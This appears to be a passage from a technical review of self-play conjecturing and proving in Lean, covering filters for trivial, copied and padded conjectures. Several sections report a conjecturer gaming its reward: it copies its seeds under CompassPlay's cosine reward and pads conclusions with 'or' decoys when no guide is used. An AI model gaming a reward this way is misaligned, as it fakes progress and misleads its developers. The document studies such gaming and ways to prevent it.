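Xin and colleagues had earlier relied on a language model's judgment to remove over-simple statements from their machine-translated competition problems. They had DeepSeek-Prover translate each Lean statement back into English, analyse it, and grade it "excellent", "good", "above average", "fair" or "poor". They discarded statements with the bottom two grades.

The prompt lists five criteria: relevance to current research, complexity and depth, interdisciplinary potential, the needs of the Lean community, and innovativeness. These are odd standards for school and undergraduate exercises, and none of them covers whether a known lemma proves the statement.

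Xin and colleagues report that the grades closely matched human judgement. They also trained one model on proofs of statements from the top three grades and another on an equal amount from the bottom two. The first solved 42.6 per cent of the miniF2F test problems and the second 38.1 per cent, a difference of 11 problems out of 244.

The grades were therefore somewhat useful, but perhaps not as a measure of triviality. The grading prompt included example statements from the validation half of miniF2F, so high grades may partly reflect resemblance to the benchmark. That resemblance would help a model on the test half whether or not the low-graded statements were trivial.

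### QuickSpec: discard what follows from earlier equations

Programs that generate mathematical statements had this problem long before language models. Around 1960, the logician Hao Wang wrote a program that printed theorems of logic. *The Optimist* (Davila, 2024) reports that the program produced so many in a few hours that Wang did not try to analyse them. Later programs included rules for discarding most of their output.

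QuickSpec finds equations about a given set of functions. *Conjectures, Tests and Proofs* (Johansson and Smallbone, 2021) describes how it builds expressions from the smallest upwards, evaluates them on random inputs, and proposes an equation when two expressions agree on all of them. QuickSpec then uses each equation as a rewriting rule and ignores any expression that the rules can simplify.

Suppose the functions are addition and multiplication of natural numbers. QuickSpec soon finds that x·0 always equals 0. From then on, it doesn't consider any expression that contains something multiplied by 0, so it never proposes y + x·0 = y or instances such as (x·y + x)·0 = 0. It screens out instances of a known equation however complicated the substituted term is.

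With the greatest common divisor added as a third operation, the complete output has 23 equations and takes about five seconds. It isn't free of redundancy. The list includes

x·(y + y) = y·(x + x),

which follows from two other equations on the list, x·y = y·x and x·y + x·z = x·(y + z). The program lists the special case before the general law, and the rule checks each equation only against those already found.

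Hipster, a program built on QuickSpec for the proof assistant Isabelle, applies a broader version of the rule (Johansson, Rosén and colleagues, *Hipster*, 2014). It has one tactic for "routine" reasoning and a stronger one for "difficult" reasoning. It discards any conjecture the routine tactic can prove from the definitions and the lemmas found so far, and shows the user only those that need the stronger tactic.

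### Graffiti: keep a bound only if it improves on earlier ones

Graffiti, a program Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote in the 1980s, conjectured inequalities between numerical properties of graphs. According to *Some History of the Development of Graffiti* (DeLaVina, 2004), Fajtlowicz wrote in 1988 that more than half of the program consisted of rules for deleting trivial or uninteresting conjectures.

One early rule deleted any inequality that followed from two others by transitivity, as a ≤ c follows from a ≤ b and b ≤ c. In DeLaVina's demonstration, it cut 52 inequalities to 23, only six of which DeLaVina considered interesting. Another rule rejected a conjecture about a special class of graphs if the conjecture also held for a larger class. That rule, applied to sets, would reject LeanConjecturer's theorem about semi-open sets, because the theorem's conclusion holds for all sets.

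Fajtlowicz's best-known rule is the Dalmatian heuristic. Larson and Van Cleemput (2017), in *Automated Conjecturing I*, define it with two tests. A proposed bound must hold for every graph the program has stored, and it must be strictly better than all earlier bounds for at least one of those graphs. The program also removes an older bound once it is no longer the best for any stored graph.

A small example is upper bounds on the independence number α of a graph, the size of the largest set of vertices with no two joined by an edge. Here n is the number of vertices, δ is the smallest number of edges at any vertex, and μ is the largest number of edges no two of which share a vertex.

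| Graph | α | n − 1 | n − δ | n − μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph on 4 vertices | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Star with 3 leaves | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Cycle of 5 vertices | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Path of 4 vertices | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Suppose the program has stored only the first three graphs and the bound α ≤ n − 1. The bound α ≤ n − δ holds for all three and is better for the complete graph and the cycle, so the program accepts it. It then deletes n − 1, which is no longer the best for any of them. It rejects α ≤ n − μ, because that bound never beats n − δ on these graphs. If the user adds the path, the program now accepts n − μ, because it gives 2 for the path and n − δ gives 3.

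The program keeps a bound only if it is the single best one for some stored graph, so it can never hold more bounds than graphs, and variants cannot flood the list. Users can also load known theorems as starting bounds. In one of Larson and Van Cleemput's runs, the program proposed an already known theorem bounding another graph property. They note that loading the existing theory would have prevented this.

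A false bound can displace true ones if the stored graphs don't include a counterexample. Davila reports that Fajtlowicz's program therefore kept the displaced conjectures separately in case someone refuted the new one. LeanConjecturer could keep a similar reserve of statements it rejects because of an earlier, unproved conjecture.

### Can these rules work with Mathlib?

QuickSpec's method of generating equations doesn't work for Mathlib. Johansson and Smallbone say the search becomes intractable with about 30 functions or with expressions of more than about nine symbols. QuickSpec also has to evaluate expressions on random inputs, which is often impossible for real numbers or topological spaces. Most Mathlib theorems have hypotheses, and QuickSpec finds conditional statements only if the user specifies the possible conditions in advance.

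The part of the method that rejects what follows from earlier results carries over better, because it doesn't require generating every expression. `exact?` already applies a version of it to all of Mathlib, but in a single step, whereas QuickSpec's rules can rewrite an expression many times. A filter could allow short chains of lemmas, which would catch the closure example, but the number of possible chains grows quickly with the size of the library. It could handle more rewriting with e-graphs, data structures that store many equal expressions compactly. According to *Rewrite Rule Inference Using Equality Saturation* (2021), a system called TheSy uses e-graphs to remove redundant equations, and typically finds fewer and more powerful equations than earlier tools.

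The Dalmatian heuristic compares numbers, so it can't be applied to a theorem such as "the union of two α-open sets is α-open". It could still work for inequalities, which are common in LeanWorkbook. For example, suppose the program is collecting lower bounds on (1 + x)² for x between 0 and 1 and has already stored 1 + 2x. The LeanWorkbook bound 1 + x² is never tighter, since x² ≤ 2x on that range. At x = 1/2, the bounds are 2 and 1.25, and the true value is 2.25.

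The rule would also reject the claim from Dong and Ma's conjecturer that a certain remainder is at most 1, if the program had already stored the stronger bound of 0. But someone would have to identify which conjectures bound the same quantity under the same conditions, which is easy when a program generates bounds on one chosen quantity and harder with free-form Lean statements.

### Triviality depends on the tools and the prover

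All these filters compare a statement with some current level of ability, and that level changes. In one of their examples, Johansson and colleagues had Hipster explore functions on binary trees. `mirror` swaps left and right throughout a tree, and `leftmost` and `rightmost` return the values at its two ends. Hipster found that

leftmost (mirror t) = rightmost t and mirror (mirror t) = t.

The companion fact follows in two steps:

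rightmost (mirror t) = leftmost (mirror (mirror t)) = leftmost t.

Hipster discarded this fact as routine when its routine tactic included Metis, a general-purpose prover, but kept it as a lemma worth showing when the tactic included only Isabelle's simplifier. In the same exploration, Hipster also presented a fact about reversing lists that was already in Isabelle's library, because it hadn't been labelled for the simplifier. Lean's `simp` depends on labels in the same way.

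New lemmas can make old problems easy. Johansson and Smallbone tested the automated prover Vampire on 50 theorems about recursive functions, and it proved 7. When they let it first prove equations QuickSpec had suggested and use them as lemmas, it proved 25 of the same 50. A filter that discarded such equations as trivial would have removed that help.

A prover's ability can change without training. Kasaura and colleagues asked o3 to re-prove the 2,123 theorems from their main experiment. It proved 91 per cent when it saw only the basic definitions, and 99 per cent when it also saw the library that existed before each theorem. They didn't use GPT-5 in these experiments because they had designed the tasks for o3, and GPT-5 was too good at them from the start.

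Training changes the solve rate more gradually. On the 192 topology conjectures, DeepSeek-Prover-V2's share of successful attempts rose from 9 to 22 per cent, while the number of conjectures with at least one proof rose only from 47 to 50. Most of the improvement was on statements the prover could already prove. Some of these statements would pass a solve-rate test at the start of training and fail it at the end.

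The solve-rate test adjusts to this if the program measures each statement again, but a label from an earlier round can be out of date. A fixed test with `aesop` keeps passing the same statements even after the prover has learned to prove them every time, and a new version of Lean or Mathlib can change its results. The count of 3,776 non-trivial conjectures therefore applies to one release of Lean, the matching version of Mathlib, and one tactic.

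A useful test limits the prover's effort to somewhat below what the current prover can manage, and the designers have to raise that limit as the prover improves. Without a limit, a filter that used a strong enough prover with enough attempts would reject every conjecture within its reach and keep only statements that are false or too hard to prove.

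## How are renamed and reworded copies caught?

A copy of a theorem takes as much work to prove as the original, so a test for easy statements won't catch it if the original is hard. Lean's `exact?` would find an original that is in Mathlib, but most seeds come from problem datasets outside the library. To recognize a copy, the training program has to compare the conjecture with other statements, starting with the conjecture's seed.

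*CompassPlay*, a self-play method published in September 2026, provides the clearest measurements of copying. With one version of its reward, the conjecturer learned to do little except repeat its seeds.

### A reward for resembling the seed

CompassPlay compares gradients to try to reward conjectures for how much they would help the prover instead of how hard they are. A model's loss on a proof measures how improbable the proof's text is under the model. The gradient lists, for each model parameter, how the loss changes when that parameter changes. A training step moves the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

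Let g be the gradient for a proof of the new conjecture, and let g_ref be the gradient for a reference proof, one that represents what the prover should get better at. A training step of size η on the conjecture's proof lowers the loss on the reference proof by about

η ⟨g, g_ref⟩.

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. The inner product also grows with the length of g, so a conjecture could score well just by having a large gradient. CompassPlay therefore divides by both lengths:

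r = ⟨g, g_ref⟩ / (‖g‖ ‖g_ref‖).

This is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so it lies between −1 and 1. If it is positive, a small gradient step on the conjecture's proof should also make the reference proof more likely.

For a coding version of the method, the CompassPlay team used 32 mathematics problems with known solutions as the reference and never showed them to the conjecturer. The team had no such set of reference proofs for Lean, so it used the seeds, which are targets the prover has already proved. The conjecturer sees each seed's statement, and g_ref comes from the prover's own proof of it.

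With this reference, the easiest way for the conjecturer to get a high reward is to repeat the seed. If it copies the seed word for word and the prover finds the same proof, g and g_ref are identical and the reward is 1, the maximum. Renaming x to y changes some of the text, but the prover would learn almost the same thing from the proof, so the cosine should stay high. A new lemma usually needs a different proof and scores lower. The program averages g over up to four accepted proofs, so even an exact copy may score slightly below 1.

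The solve rate (s) is only a weak check against copies. CompassPlay keeps Bailey and colleagues' rule against conjectures that are never solved or are among the easiest 30 per cent of their batch. The rule usually excludes copies of seeds that the prover solves every time, but not copies of seeds that it solves only occasionally.

The team tested this on the 3,323 targets of Bailey and colleagues, with one run for each version of the reward. The conjecturer and the prover both started as copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B. The team counted an eligible conjecture as a copy if its text overlapped with the seed's by more than 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The copy rate reached 96 per cent at iteration 75 with the cosine reward, but fell below 1 per cent by iteration 40 with the ordinary difficulty reward, 1 − s.

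A separate audit compared conjectures with their seeds, ignoring differences in names and spacing. At iteration 39, 77.5 per cent of eligible conjectures under the cosine reward were identical to their seeds by this test, compared with 0.27 per cent under the difficulty reward. The two runs shared a training setup and differed in the reward, so this is good evidence of specification gaming, but with only one run of each, it is unclear how much the rates vary between runs.

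The run with the difficulty reward also used solved seeds, so the conjecturer could have earned a high reward by copying a seed that the prover rarely solves. However, it almost never copied seeds. This may be because a copy is only about as hard as its seed, and a conjecturer rewarded for difficulty can often do better by changing the statement.

### How much did copying cost?

The remedy was to multiply the cosine by a novelty factor, where J is the overlap between the conjecture and its seed:

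r = cos(g, g_ref) × (1 − J).

An exact copy has J = 1 and scores 0. The copy rate then stayed below 0.5 per cent from iteration 60 to 150. The team also tried each factor alone. The last column of the table shows how many more targets were solved than with the difficulty reward, averaged over checkpoints from iteration 15 to 115.

| Reward | Copy rate at iteration 115 | Gain over difficulty reward (targets) |
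|---|---|---|
| Cosine alone | 71.2% | +3.1 |
| Novelty alone | 0% | −7.9 |
| Cosine × novelty | 0% | +13.6 |

Copying did little measurable harm. The prover still solved slightly more targets with the conjecturer that mostly copied its seeds than with the difficulty reward. Adding the novelty factor led it to solve another 10.5 targets, in runs that eventually solved about 2,000.

Two things probably kept the harm small. First, the prover attempts every unsolved target in each iteration whatever the conjecturer writes, so much of its training doesn't depend on the conjectures. Second, a copied seed can still be useful practice. The prover trains only on proofs of statements it solves at most half the time, so a copy that reaches the training data repeats a target that the prover has solved but doesn't yet solve reliably.

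The conjecturer rewarded for novelty alone never copied, but its prover solved the fewest targets of the three. The factor 1 − J is highest for a statement that shares no text with the seed, even if the statement is irrelevant to what the prover needs to learn. Novelty seems to work better as a penalty on copying than as a goal, with another term needed to steer the conjecturer towards useful statements.

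All these gaps are small. A difference of 7.9 targets is about 0.2 per cent of the target set, and another run might change the order. After 150 iterations, the totals were 2,031 targets with both factors and 2,010 with the difficulty reward. The difference looks larger in computing time, because progress is slow late in training and a small lead in targets corresponds to many iterations. With both factors, the prover took 93 iterations to match what the difficulty reward achieved in 150, which saved 40 per cent of the GPU-hours.

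Another remedy is to leave the reference problem out of the conjecturer's prompt, so that the conjecturer can't copy it directly. The coding version did this and had no novelty factor.

### What token overlap measures

The overlap J is the Jaccard similarity of the two statements' tokens, the small units into which a program splits text. It is the number of distinct tokens that appear in both statements, divided by the number that appear in either. Here is the LeanWorkbook inequality again, without its name, followed by a copy with every variable renamed:

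```
(x : ℝ) (hx : 0 ≤ x ∧ x ≤ 1) : 1 + x^2 ≤ (1 + x)^2
(y : ℝ) (hy : 0 ≤ y ∧ y ≤ 1) : 1 + y^2 ≤ (1 + y)^2
```

If every name, number and symbol counts as one token, each statement has 13 distinct tokens. They share 11, all except the names, and have 15 between them, so J = 11/15 ≈ 0.73. This is below 0.8, so the copy-rate measure would not count this as a copy, and the novelty factor would leave it with 27 per cent of its cosine reward.

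In general, if a statement has n distinct tokens and the copy replaces m of them with new names, then

J = (n − m) / (n + m).

J falls to 0.8 when one-ninth of a statement's distinct tokens are renamed. Statements with many named variables and hypotheses are the easiest to disguise. One of Dong and Ma's sample prompts contains an inequality with three variables and four named hypotheses. These seven names are among its 22 distinct tokens, and renaming all of them lowers J to 15/29, or about 0.52.

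The next table compares the first inequality with several other statements. Dong and Ma's conjecturer generated the generalization, (1 + x)²ⁿ ≥ 1 + xⁿ, from this seed. The reworded copy is the earlier theorem `copy`, which also changes the hypothesis and the inequality sign.

| Statement compared with the seed | Shared tokens / all tokens | J | Novelty factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 13/13 | 1.00 | 0 |
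| Opposite claim, (1 + x)² ≤ 1 + x² | 13/13 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Renamed copy | 11/15 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Dong and Ma's generalization | 13/20 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Reworded copy | 10/17 | 0.59 | 0.41 |

The reworded copy gets more credit for novelty than the real generalization. The opposite claim gets none because Jaccard similarity ignores token order. That claim is false for any x above 0, but for other seeds the converse may be a good conjecture, and the novelty factor would reduce its reward to zero too.

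The novelty factor therefore leaves a conjecturer room to copy its seeds under new names. The audit suggests that this conjecturer rarely did so. At iteration 40, only 1.01 per cent of eligible conjectures under the combined reward were pure renamings. However, 4.48 per cent were near copies, with an overlap of at least 0.9 once names were standardized. Only 1.46 per cent had a raw overlap above 0.8, so the raw measure missed at least two-thirds of the near copies.

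In the run without the novelty factor, disguising copies did not raise the conjecturer's reward. At the audited iteration, 91 per cent of eligible conjectures had a raw overlap above 0.8, so most of the pure renamings must have kept most of their original tokens. A copy-rate measure that works well on this conjecturer may work less well on one rewarded for low overlap. The audit covered only one early iteration of each run, so it can't show whether disguised copies became more common later.

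An exact copy also doesn't always get the lowest reward. The cosine can be negative, and the program rescales the rewards in each batch to run from 0 to 1. If some conjectures in the batch score below 0, a copy that scores 0 gets a higher rescaled reward than they do.

### Standardizing the names

Renaming is easy to undo. The program replaces each variable or hypothesis name with a standard label, in order of appearance, and then compares the results. Both versions of the LeanWorkbook inequality become:

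```
(v1 : ℝ) (v2 : 0 ≤ v1 ∧ v1 ≤ 1) : 1 + v1^2 ≤ (1 + v1)^2
```

Comparing standardized statements takes almost no computing time, because the program can store a short fingerprint of each one and look up every new conjecture among all the earlier ones. Comparing each conjecture only with its own seed would miss repeats when the conjecturer writes the same statement for many different seeds. Dong and Ma remove duplicates from the prover's training data by exact match, which leaves renamed copies in.

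Standardizing names doesn't catch the reworded copy, because its hypotheses and inequality sign still differ. A designer could add rules that sort the hypotheses and write every inequality with ≤, but each rule covers only one kind of rewording.

Lean has a built-in notion of sameness called definitional equality. It ignores the names of bound variables, unfolds definitions and carries out computations. It is still very strict. For a natural number n, Lean treats n + 0 and n as definitionally equal, but not 0 + n and n, because of how the library defines addition.

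Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) measured how strict definitional equality is in *Rethinking and Improving Autoformalization*. They paired 200 machine translations with reference translations of the same problems, and experts judged 70 of the pairs equivalent. Definitional equality matched 8 of the 70 and made no false matches. These independent translations probably differ more than a typical copy does from its seed.

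Other methods compare the structure of statements. *Generalized Tree Edit Distance (GTED)* (2025) measures how many edits it takes to turn one statement's syntax tree into the other's. According to Li and colleagues, renaming a bound variable adds less to the distance than other edits do. Such a distance could replace Jaccard similarity in the novelty factor, and it would distinguish an inequality from its converse. *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements* pairs the variables and components of two statements, then compares the components. It accepts more pairs as equivalent than a comparison of syntax would, but fewer than full logical equivalence would.

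### Proving one statement from the other

A more flexible test is whether the seed makes the conjecture easy to prove. The reworded copy looks quite different from its seed, but it has a one-line proof that cites the seed.

According to Bourke and Klein in *Tools/solve_direct.ML*, Isabelle's `solve_direct` tool checks whether an existing theorem directly solves a newly stated one, and can be used to find duplicate lemmas. In their Isabelle runs, Dong and Ma treated a conjecture as invalid if `solve_direct` found it equivalent to the statement in the prompt. They don't say how many conjectures this filter removed or describe a similar one for their Lean run.

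Isabelle's `solve_direct` tool checks whether a statement directly matches a single proved theorem. Renaming variables doesn't hide a copy, because Isabelle treats the variables of a proved theorem as placeholders. But the tool doesn't rearrange the algebra first, so it can miss a copy that replaces a·b with b·a.

The direction of the test also matters. If the seed directly solves the conjecture, the conjecture may be a copy or only a special case, and losing either is usually no great harm. The reverse test would discard valuable conjectures. In another of Dong and Ma's examples, the seed gives the sum of an infinite series:

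∑ (1/4)ᵏ · √5/4 = √5/3.

The conjecturer replaced √5/4 with a variable a between 0 and 1, and the sum became a / (1 − 1/4). Setting a = √5/4 in this conjecture gives the seed, but the conjecture doesn't follow directly from the seed. A filter that rejected every conjecture that implies its seed would throw out this generalization.

A test of whether two statements are equivalent must check that each follows from the other. The best-known such test for Lean is BEq (Bidirectional Extended Definitional Equivalence), which Liu and colleagues introduced.

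1. The program adds Q to the Lean file as a theorem, with `sorry` in place of a proof.

2. It runs `exact?` on P. This may find a proof that cites Q.

3. If that fails, a language model writes several short proofs using only eleven basic tactics. The list leaves out powerful automation such as `simp` and `nlinarith`.

4. The program accepts a proof only if it compiles and uses Q.

It then swaps P and Q. Without the restrictions on tactics and attempts, any two proved statements would count as the same.

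Liu and colleagues give an example of a theorem about finite groups with an even number of elements. One version uses the condition that the size is even, and the other uses the condition that it leaves remainder 0 when divided by 2. Standardizing names wouldn't match the two versions, but `exact?` finds the library fact that connects the conditions, and the rest of the proof cites the other version.

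On the 200 labelled pairs, BEq recognized 51 of the 70 equivalent ones and made no false matches. In the experiments for *Generalized Tree Edit Distance (GTED)*, it recognized only 47 per cent of the equivalent pairs from miniF2F and 16 per cent of those from ProofNet. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* introduced BEq+, which replaces the language model with a fixed list of proof strategies. On a larger set of labelled pairs, BEq+ recognized 48 per cent of the equivalent ones, compared with 31 per cent for a version based on `exact?` alone.

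The simplest version of BEq, which uses only `exact?`, needs little enough computation to run inside a training loop. *StepFun-Formalizer* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used it as the reward for a translation model. The paper also used it to sort 16 candidate translations of each problem into groups of equivalent statements, and kept one from the largest group. A self-play program could group its conjectures in a similar way and keep one from each group.

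Researchers developed these tests to judge translations, and their errors have different consequences in self-play. A test that wrongly reports a match would let a bad translation through, but in self-play it would discard a new conjecture as a copy of its seed. A test that misses a real match would reject a good translation, but in self-play it would let a copy through. BEq makes few false matches and misses many real ones, so as a copy filter it would rarely discard a new lemma but would let many reworded copies through.

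False matches become more likely when both statements are easy to prove. Li and colleagues assembled 100 pairs of non-equivalent statements, and BEq+ accepted 54 as equivalent, including 13 of the 14 that combined a statement with an unrelated true fact. Checking that a proof names the other statement isn't enough, because the proof may not need it. Li and colleagues chose the pairs to expose such weaknesses, so the 54 per cent doesn't estimate how often false matches occur in practice.

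One of their safeguards would be easy to use in self-play. It repeats the proof steps without the other statement and rejects the match if they still succeed. A copy filter could run the same limited search on a conjecture twice, once with the seed and once without. If only the first search succeeds, it needed the seed. If both succeed, the conjecture is easy even without the seed, and a test for trivial statements should handle it.

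BEq+ also judged the two statements equivalent in all 18 pairs where Li and colleagues had added an easy extra claim to one of them. This is an error when judging translations, but in self-play it would catch padded copies of the seed.

Li and colleagues also found that a better search can recognize more equivalent pairs. Their search without a language model recognized 65 per cent of 407 equivalent pairs, and giving it about nine times as much computing time added at most three pairs. When a language model wrote the proofs and an automatic audit checked each step, the figure rose to 81 per cent, with no false matches among 104 non-equivalent pairs. For 67 of those 104, the audit certified an implication in only one direction. In self-play, such a result could identify a conjecture that is just a special case or a weaker version of its seed.

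Computing time limits how widely a program can apply these tests. The search without a model took an average of 30.5 seconds per equivalent pair on a laptop processor, although half the pairs took two seconds or less. At that average, comparing each of the 3.6 million conjectures from Dong and Ma's Lean run with its own seed would take about 30,000 processor-hours. Pairs that don't match tend to take longer, because the search continues until it runs out of options. Comparing every conjecture with every other would mean about 6.5 trillion pairs. A practical filter would use standardized text to search the whole history, and run the proof-based tests only on the seed and a few of the closest matches.

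### Solved and unsolved seeds

The choice of seeds can remove the reward for copying before any filter runs. Bailey and colleagues seed their conjecturer only with targets that the prover hasn't yet solved. A copy of such a target is about as hard as the original, so the prover usually fails all eight attempts, the solve rate is 0 and the conjecturer earns nothing.

This protection gets stronger as training goes on. If a target is still unsolved after 50 iterations, or 400 attempts, the prover's chance of success on each attempt is probably below 0.75 per cent, because at that rate throughout it would have had about a 95 per cent chance of solving the target by then. Even at 0.75 per cent, the prover would have only about a 6 per cent chance of solving a copy in eight attempts, and the expected difficulty reward would be about 0.05. A copy of a solved seed that the prover proves on about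 a quarter of its attempts would earn 0.65 on average.

The protection is weaker early in training because, after one iteration, the prover has tried each unsolved target only eight times. If the prover has a 5 per cent chance of success per attempt, a copy would earn an average reward of about 0.29.

When a copy of an unsolved target does earn a reward, the run usually benefits, because the copy has in effect given the prover eight extra attempts at the target. The prover trains on what is really a proof of the target, and will probably solve the target itself soon afterwards. The target then stops being a seed.

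Bailey and colleagues also prompt the conjecturer not to repeat the target or merely rename its variables and premises, and their guide model gives copies the lowest relevance score. They don't report a copy rate, so the contribution of each measure is unknown.

CompassPlay couldn't use unsolved seeds because computing the reference gradient for its reward requires a proof of the seed. The team therefore changed Bailey and colleagues' training setup to use solved targets, which removed the protection that unsolved seeds gave against copies. Dong and Ma also start from solved statements. If the prover solved a seed in only a few of its 32 attempts, a copy of that seed could satisfy their solve-rate rule. The copy would probably satisfy their lemma rule too, since the seed's proof already uses the lemma.

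Using unsolved seeds discourages a conjecturer from copying its seed, but the conjecturer could still restate a library theorem or reuse an earlier conjecture that earned a high reward, changing the names each time. CompassPlay calculates copy rates by comparing each conjecture only with its own seed, so those rates wouldn't reveal such repetition.

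## What happens when the conjecturer makes statements complicated instead of deep?

A conjecturer can also make a statement harder to prove by making it longer. The longer statement can be consistent, follow from no single lemma and look quite unlike its seed, so it can pass the tests for contradictions, library instances and copies.

The system of Poesia and colleagues already tended towards length, and its measure of difficulty probably contributed. It uses the log-likelihood of the proof found by the search, which is the sum of the log-probabilities that the model gave to each step. Ten routine steps with probability 0.8 each have a combined probability of about 0.11, while three steps that each require a real choice, with probability 0.5, have one of 0.125. The routine proof therefore counts as slightly harder. A solve rate has the same weakness when the prover writes whole proofs, because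 one mistake in a long routine argument makes the attempt fail.

### Proof length divided by statement length

Dong and Ma added a filter to STP for what they call artificially hard conjectures with complicated goals. For each conjecture c, the program computes

E(c) = (length of the shortest accepted proof) / (length of c).

From the conjectures that already meet the solve-rate and lemma rules, it removes the 20 per cent with the lowest ratio of proof length to statement length. The idea is that a long statement with a short proof is probably difficult because of its wording.

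One of the sample outputs that Dong and Ma print for their conjecturer has a goal that is complicated instead of deep. For positive numbers a, b and c that add up to 1, it joins two unrelated claims with "and", both of which hold by a wide margin. The first is that a/a² + b/b² + c/c² is at least 3/4. But a/a² is 1/a, which is greater than 1 because a is less than 1. The same goes for b and c, so the sum is greater than 3. The second claim is that three more fractions also add up to at least 3/4. Each is 1 divided by the square of a + b + c, with the letters in a different order, so each equals 1 and their sum is 3.

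Contradictory statements show where the ratio works and where it fails. Here is one with a short proof:

```
theorem short_proof (x y z : ℝ)
    (h : (x^3*y - 7*y*z^2 + 5*x*z - 4*y^3 + 11)^2 < 0) :
    x + y = 17 * z := absurd h (not_lt.mpr (sq_nonneg _))
```

The hypothesis is that a square is negative, and the same proof works however long the squared expression is. The proof has 31 characters. If the expression grows to 300 characters, the statement has 326, and the ratio of proof length to statement length is about 0.10. These counts exclude spaces and the theorem's name.

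The vacuous theorem `hidden`, from the discussion of STP's reward, behaves differently because its proof must include expressions that don't appear in its hypothesis. The hypothesis is that a² + b² + c² is less than ab + bc + ca, and the proof must include the squares of a − b, b − c and c − a. If the conjecturer replaces a, b and c in the hypothesis with expressions of 50 characters each, the hypothesis will contain nine of these expressions and the proof six, so both grow.

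| Statement | Statement length | Proof length | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative square, 300-character expression | 326 | 31 | 0.10 |
| LeanWorkbook inequality, 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² | 31 | 15 | 0.48 |
| `hidden` with 50-character expressions | 480 | 356 | 0.74 |

If all three had passed the earlier rules, the filter would remove the negative square first, then the genuine inequality, and keep the other contradiction longest. The ratio catches complicated statements only when their proofs can leave out the complicated parts.

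Joining clauses with "and" can also leave the ratio unchanged. The proof of a joined statement is roughly the separate proofs one after another, so its ratio is roughly the total proof length divided by the total statement length. If every clause has 40 characters and needs a proof of 120, the ratio is about 3 whether the statement has one clause or ten. Only clauses with unusually short proofs, like 3 ≥ 3/4 above, lower it.

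The filter also removes a fixed share of conjectures, the lowest fifth, however many are long-winded. While long-winded statements are rare, it can remove all of them. If they reach 80 per cent of the conjectures, it can remove at most a quarter of them, and they still make up at least 75 per cent of what remains. The filter therefore has to work early, before such statements become common. Dong and Ma describe it as a heuristic and did not test a run without it, so its effect in practice is unknown.

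### Paying the conjecturer for a second opinion

Bailey and colleagues, including both researchers who developed STP, replaced the length ratio with a language model's judgement. Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), adds a guide model alongside the conjecturer and the prover. The guide reads each conjecture next to the target that prompted it and scores the conjecture for relevance and clarity.

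All three roles start from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which had been trained so heavily on Lean that it followed ordinary instructions poorly. As a guide, it produced a readable score only 55 per cent of the time. Bailey and colleagues trained it on 2,048 well-formatted examples from GPT-4.1 mini, which raised the rate to over 99 per cent, but they don't report how often the readable scores were right. The guide then stayed fixed for the whole run.

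The 3,323 targets are competition-style and school problems. Before choosing them, Bailey and colleagues removed problems that STP's trained prover solved more than half of the time, and problems that a 72-billion-parameter prover solved more than twice in eight attempts. In each round the conjecturer writes one statement for each unsolved target, which according to the prompt should be simpler than the target and useful for proving it. The conjecturer's reward is

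(1 − s) × G,

where G is the guide's score, from 0 to 8. Unsolved conjectures and the easiest 30 per cent still get nothing. With eight attempts the highest possible reward is 7/8 × 8 = 7.

SGS clearly outperformed plain reinforcement learning, in which the same prover practises on the targets without conjectures. In fewer than 80 rounds it passed the level at which plain reinforcement learning seemed likely to plateau. After about 200 rounds it had solved more targets than the 671-billion-parameter version of the same prover solves with four attempts at each. Plain reinforcement learning left 1,346 of the targets unsolved after 4 million generations (outputs sampled from the models). SGS solved almost 10 per cent of these, although it took 8 million generations.

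### The drift into "or"

Bailey and colleagues then removed the guide and changed nothing else, so the conjecturer's reward depended only on the solve rate. The share of conjectures with "or" in the conclusion rose to over 80 per cent, compared with under 10 per cent in the target set, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the length of a target's. With the guide, both measures stayed close to those of the targets.

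The paper gives an example of what each conjecturer had made by round 195 from the same target, a problem about the sides of a triangle. The guided one wrote a related problem with the side lengths in a fixed order, an assumption that a proof of the target by cases would need. The other wrote a convoluted statement full of alternatives.

The conjecturer without a guide also gave the prover far more statements that it could solve and learn from. This prover had solved fewer targets than the guided one at every point in the run, even though more training material would normally help.

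These measurements come from a trained self-play conjecturer, and the two runs differed only in the reward. That makes them, along with the copying in *CompassPlay*, the most direct evidence that a conjecturer learns to game its reward. They cover only the form of the conclusions, though, and a conclusion with "or" isn't always padded. Euclid's lemma, that a prime dividing ab divides a or b, needs the "or". But length also increased tenfold, so it's unlikely that many of the conjectures needed an "or".

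### Why alternatives are hard to prove and say little

Take the LeanWorkbook inequality again and put a decoy on each side of it:

```
theorem decoys (x : ℝ) (hx : 0 ≤ x ∧ x ≤ 1) :
    (1 + x)^3 ≤ 1 + 5*x ∨ 1 + x^2 ≤ (1 + x)^2 ∨ x^2 + 1 ≤ 2*x :=
  Or.inr (Or.inl (lean_workbook_36081 x hx))
```

The symbol ∨ means "or". The middle clause is always true. The first clause fails at x = 1, where it becomes 8 ≤ 6, and the last clause holds only at x = 1. The whole statement follows from the middle clause in one step, but it is weaker because it doesn't specify which of the three clauses holds. It is therefore a weakened consequence of the middle clause, in the sense used earlier.

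It is still harder to prove, because the prover normally has to commit to one clause, and an attempt that commits to a decoy fails. If the prover picks among three clauses at random and proves the true one with probability 0.8, it succeeds on about 27 per cent of attempts. With eight attempts, the basic difficulty reward is highest at almost exactly this success rate.

"And" makes a statement harder too, so there is a question of why this conjecturer settled on "or". A likely reason is that "or" also protects it against writing something false. Suppose that half of the clauses a conjecturer writes are true, and that the prover picks a clause at random and proves it with probability 0.8 if it is true. A statement with one clause is false half of the time. The rest of the time it is easy, and earns 0.2. The average is 0.1. With four clauses joined by "or", the possibilities are:

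| True clauses out of four | How often | Success per attempt | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/16 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4/16 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 6/16 | 0.4 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 4/16 | 0.6 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 0.8 | 0.20 |

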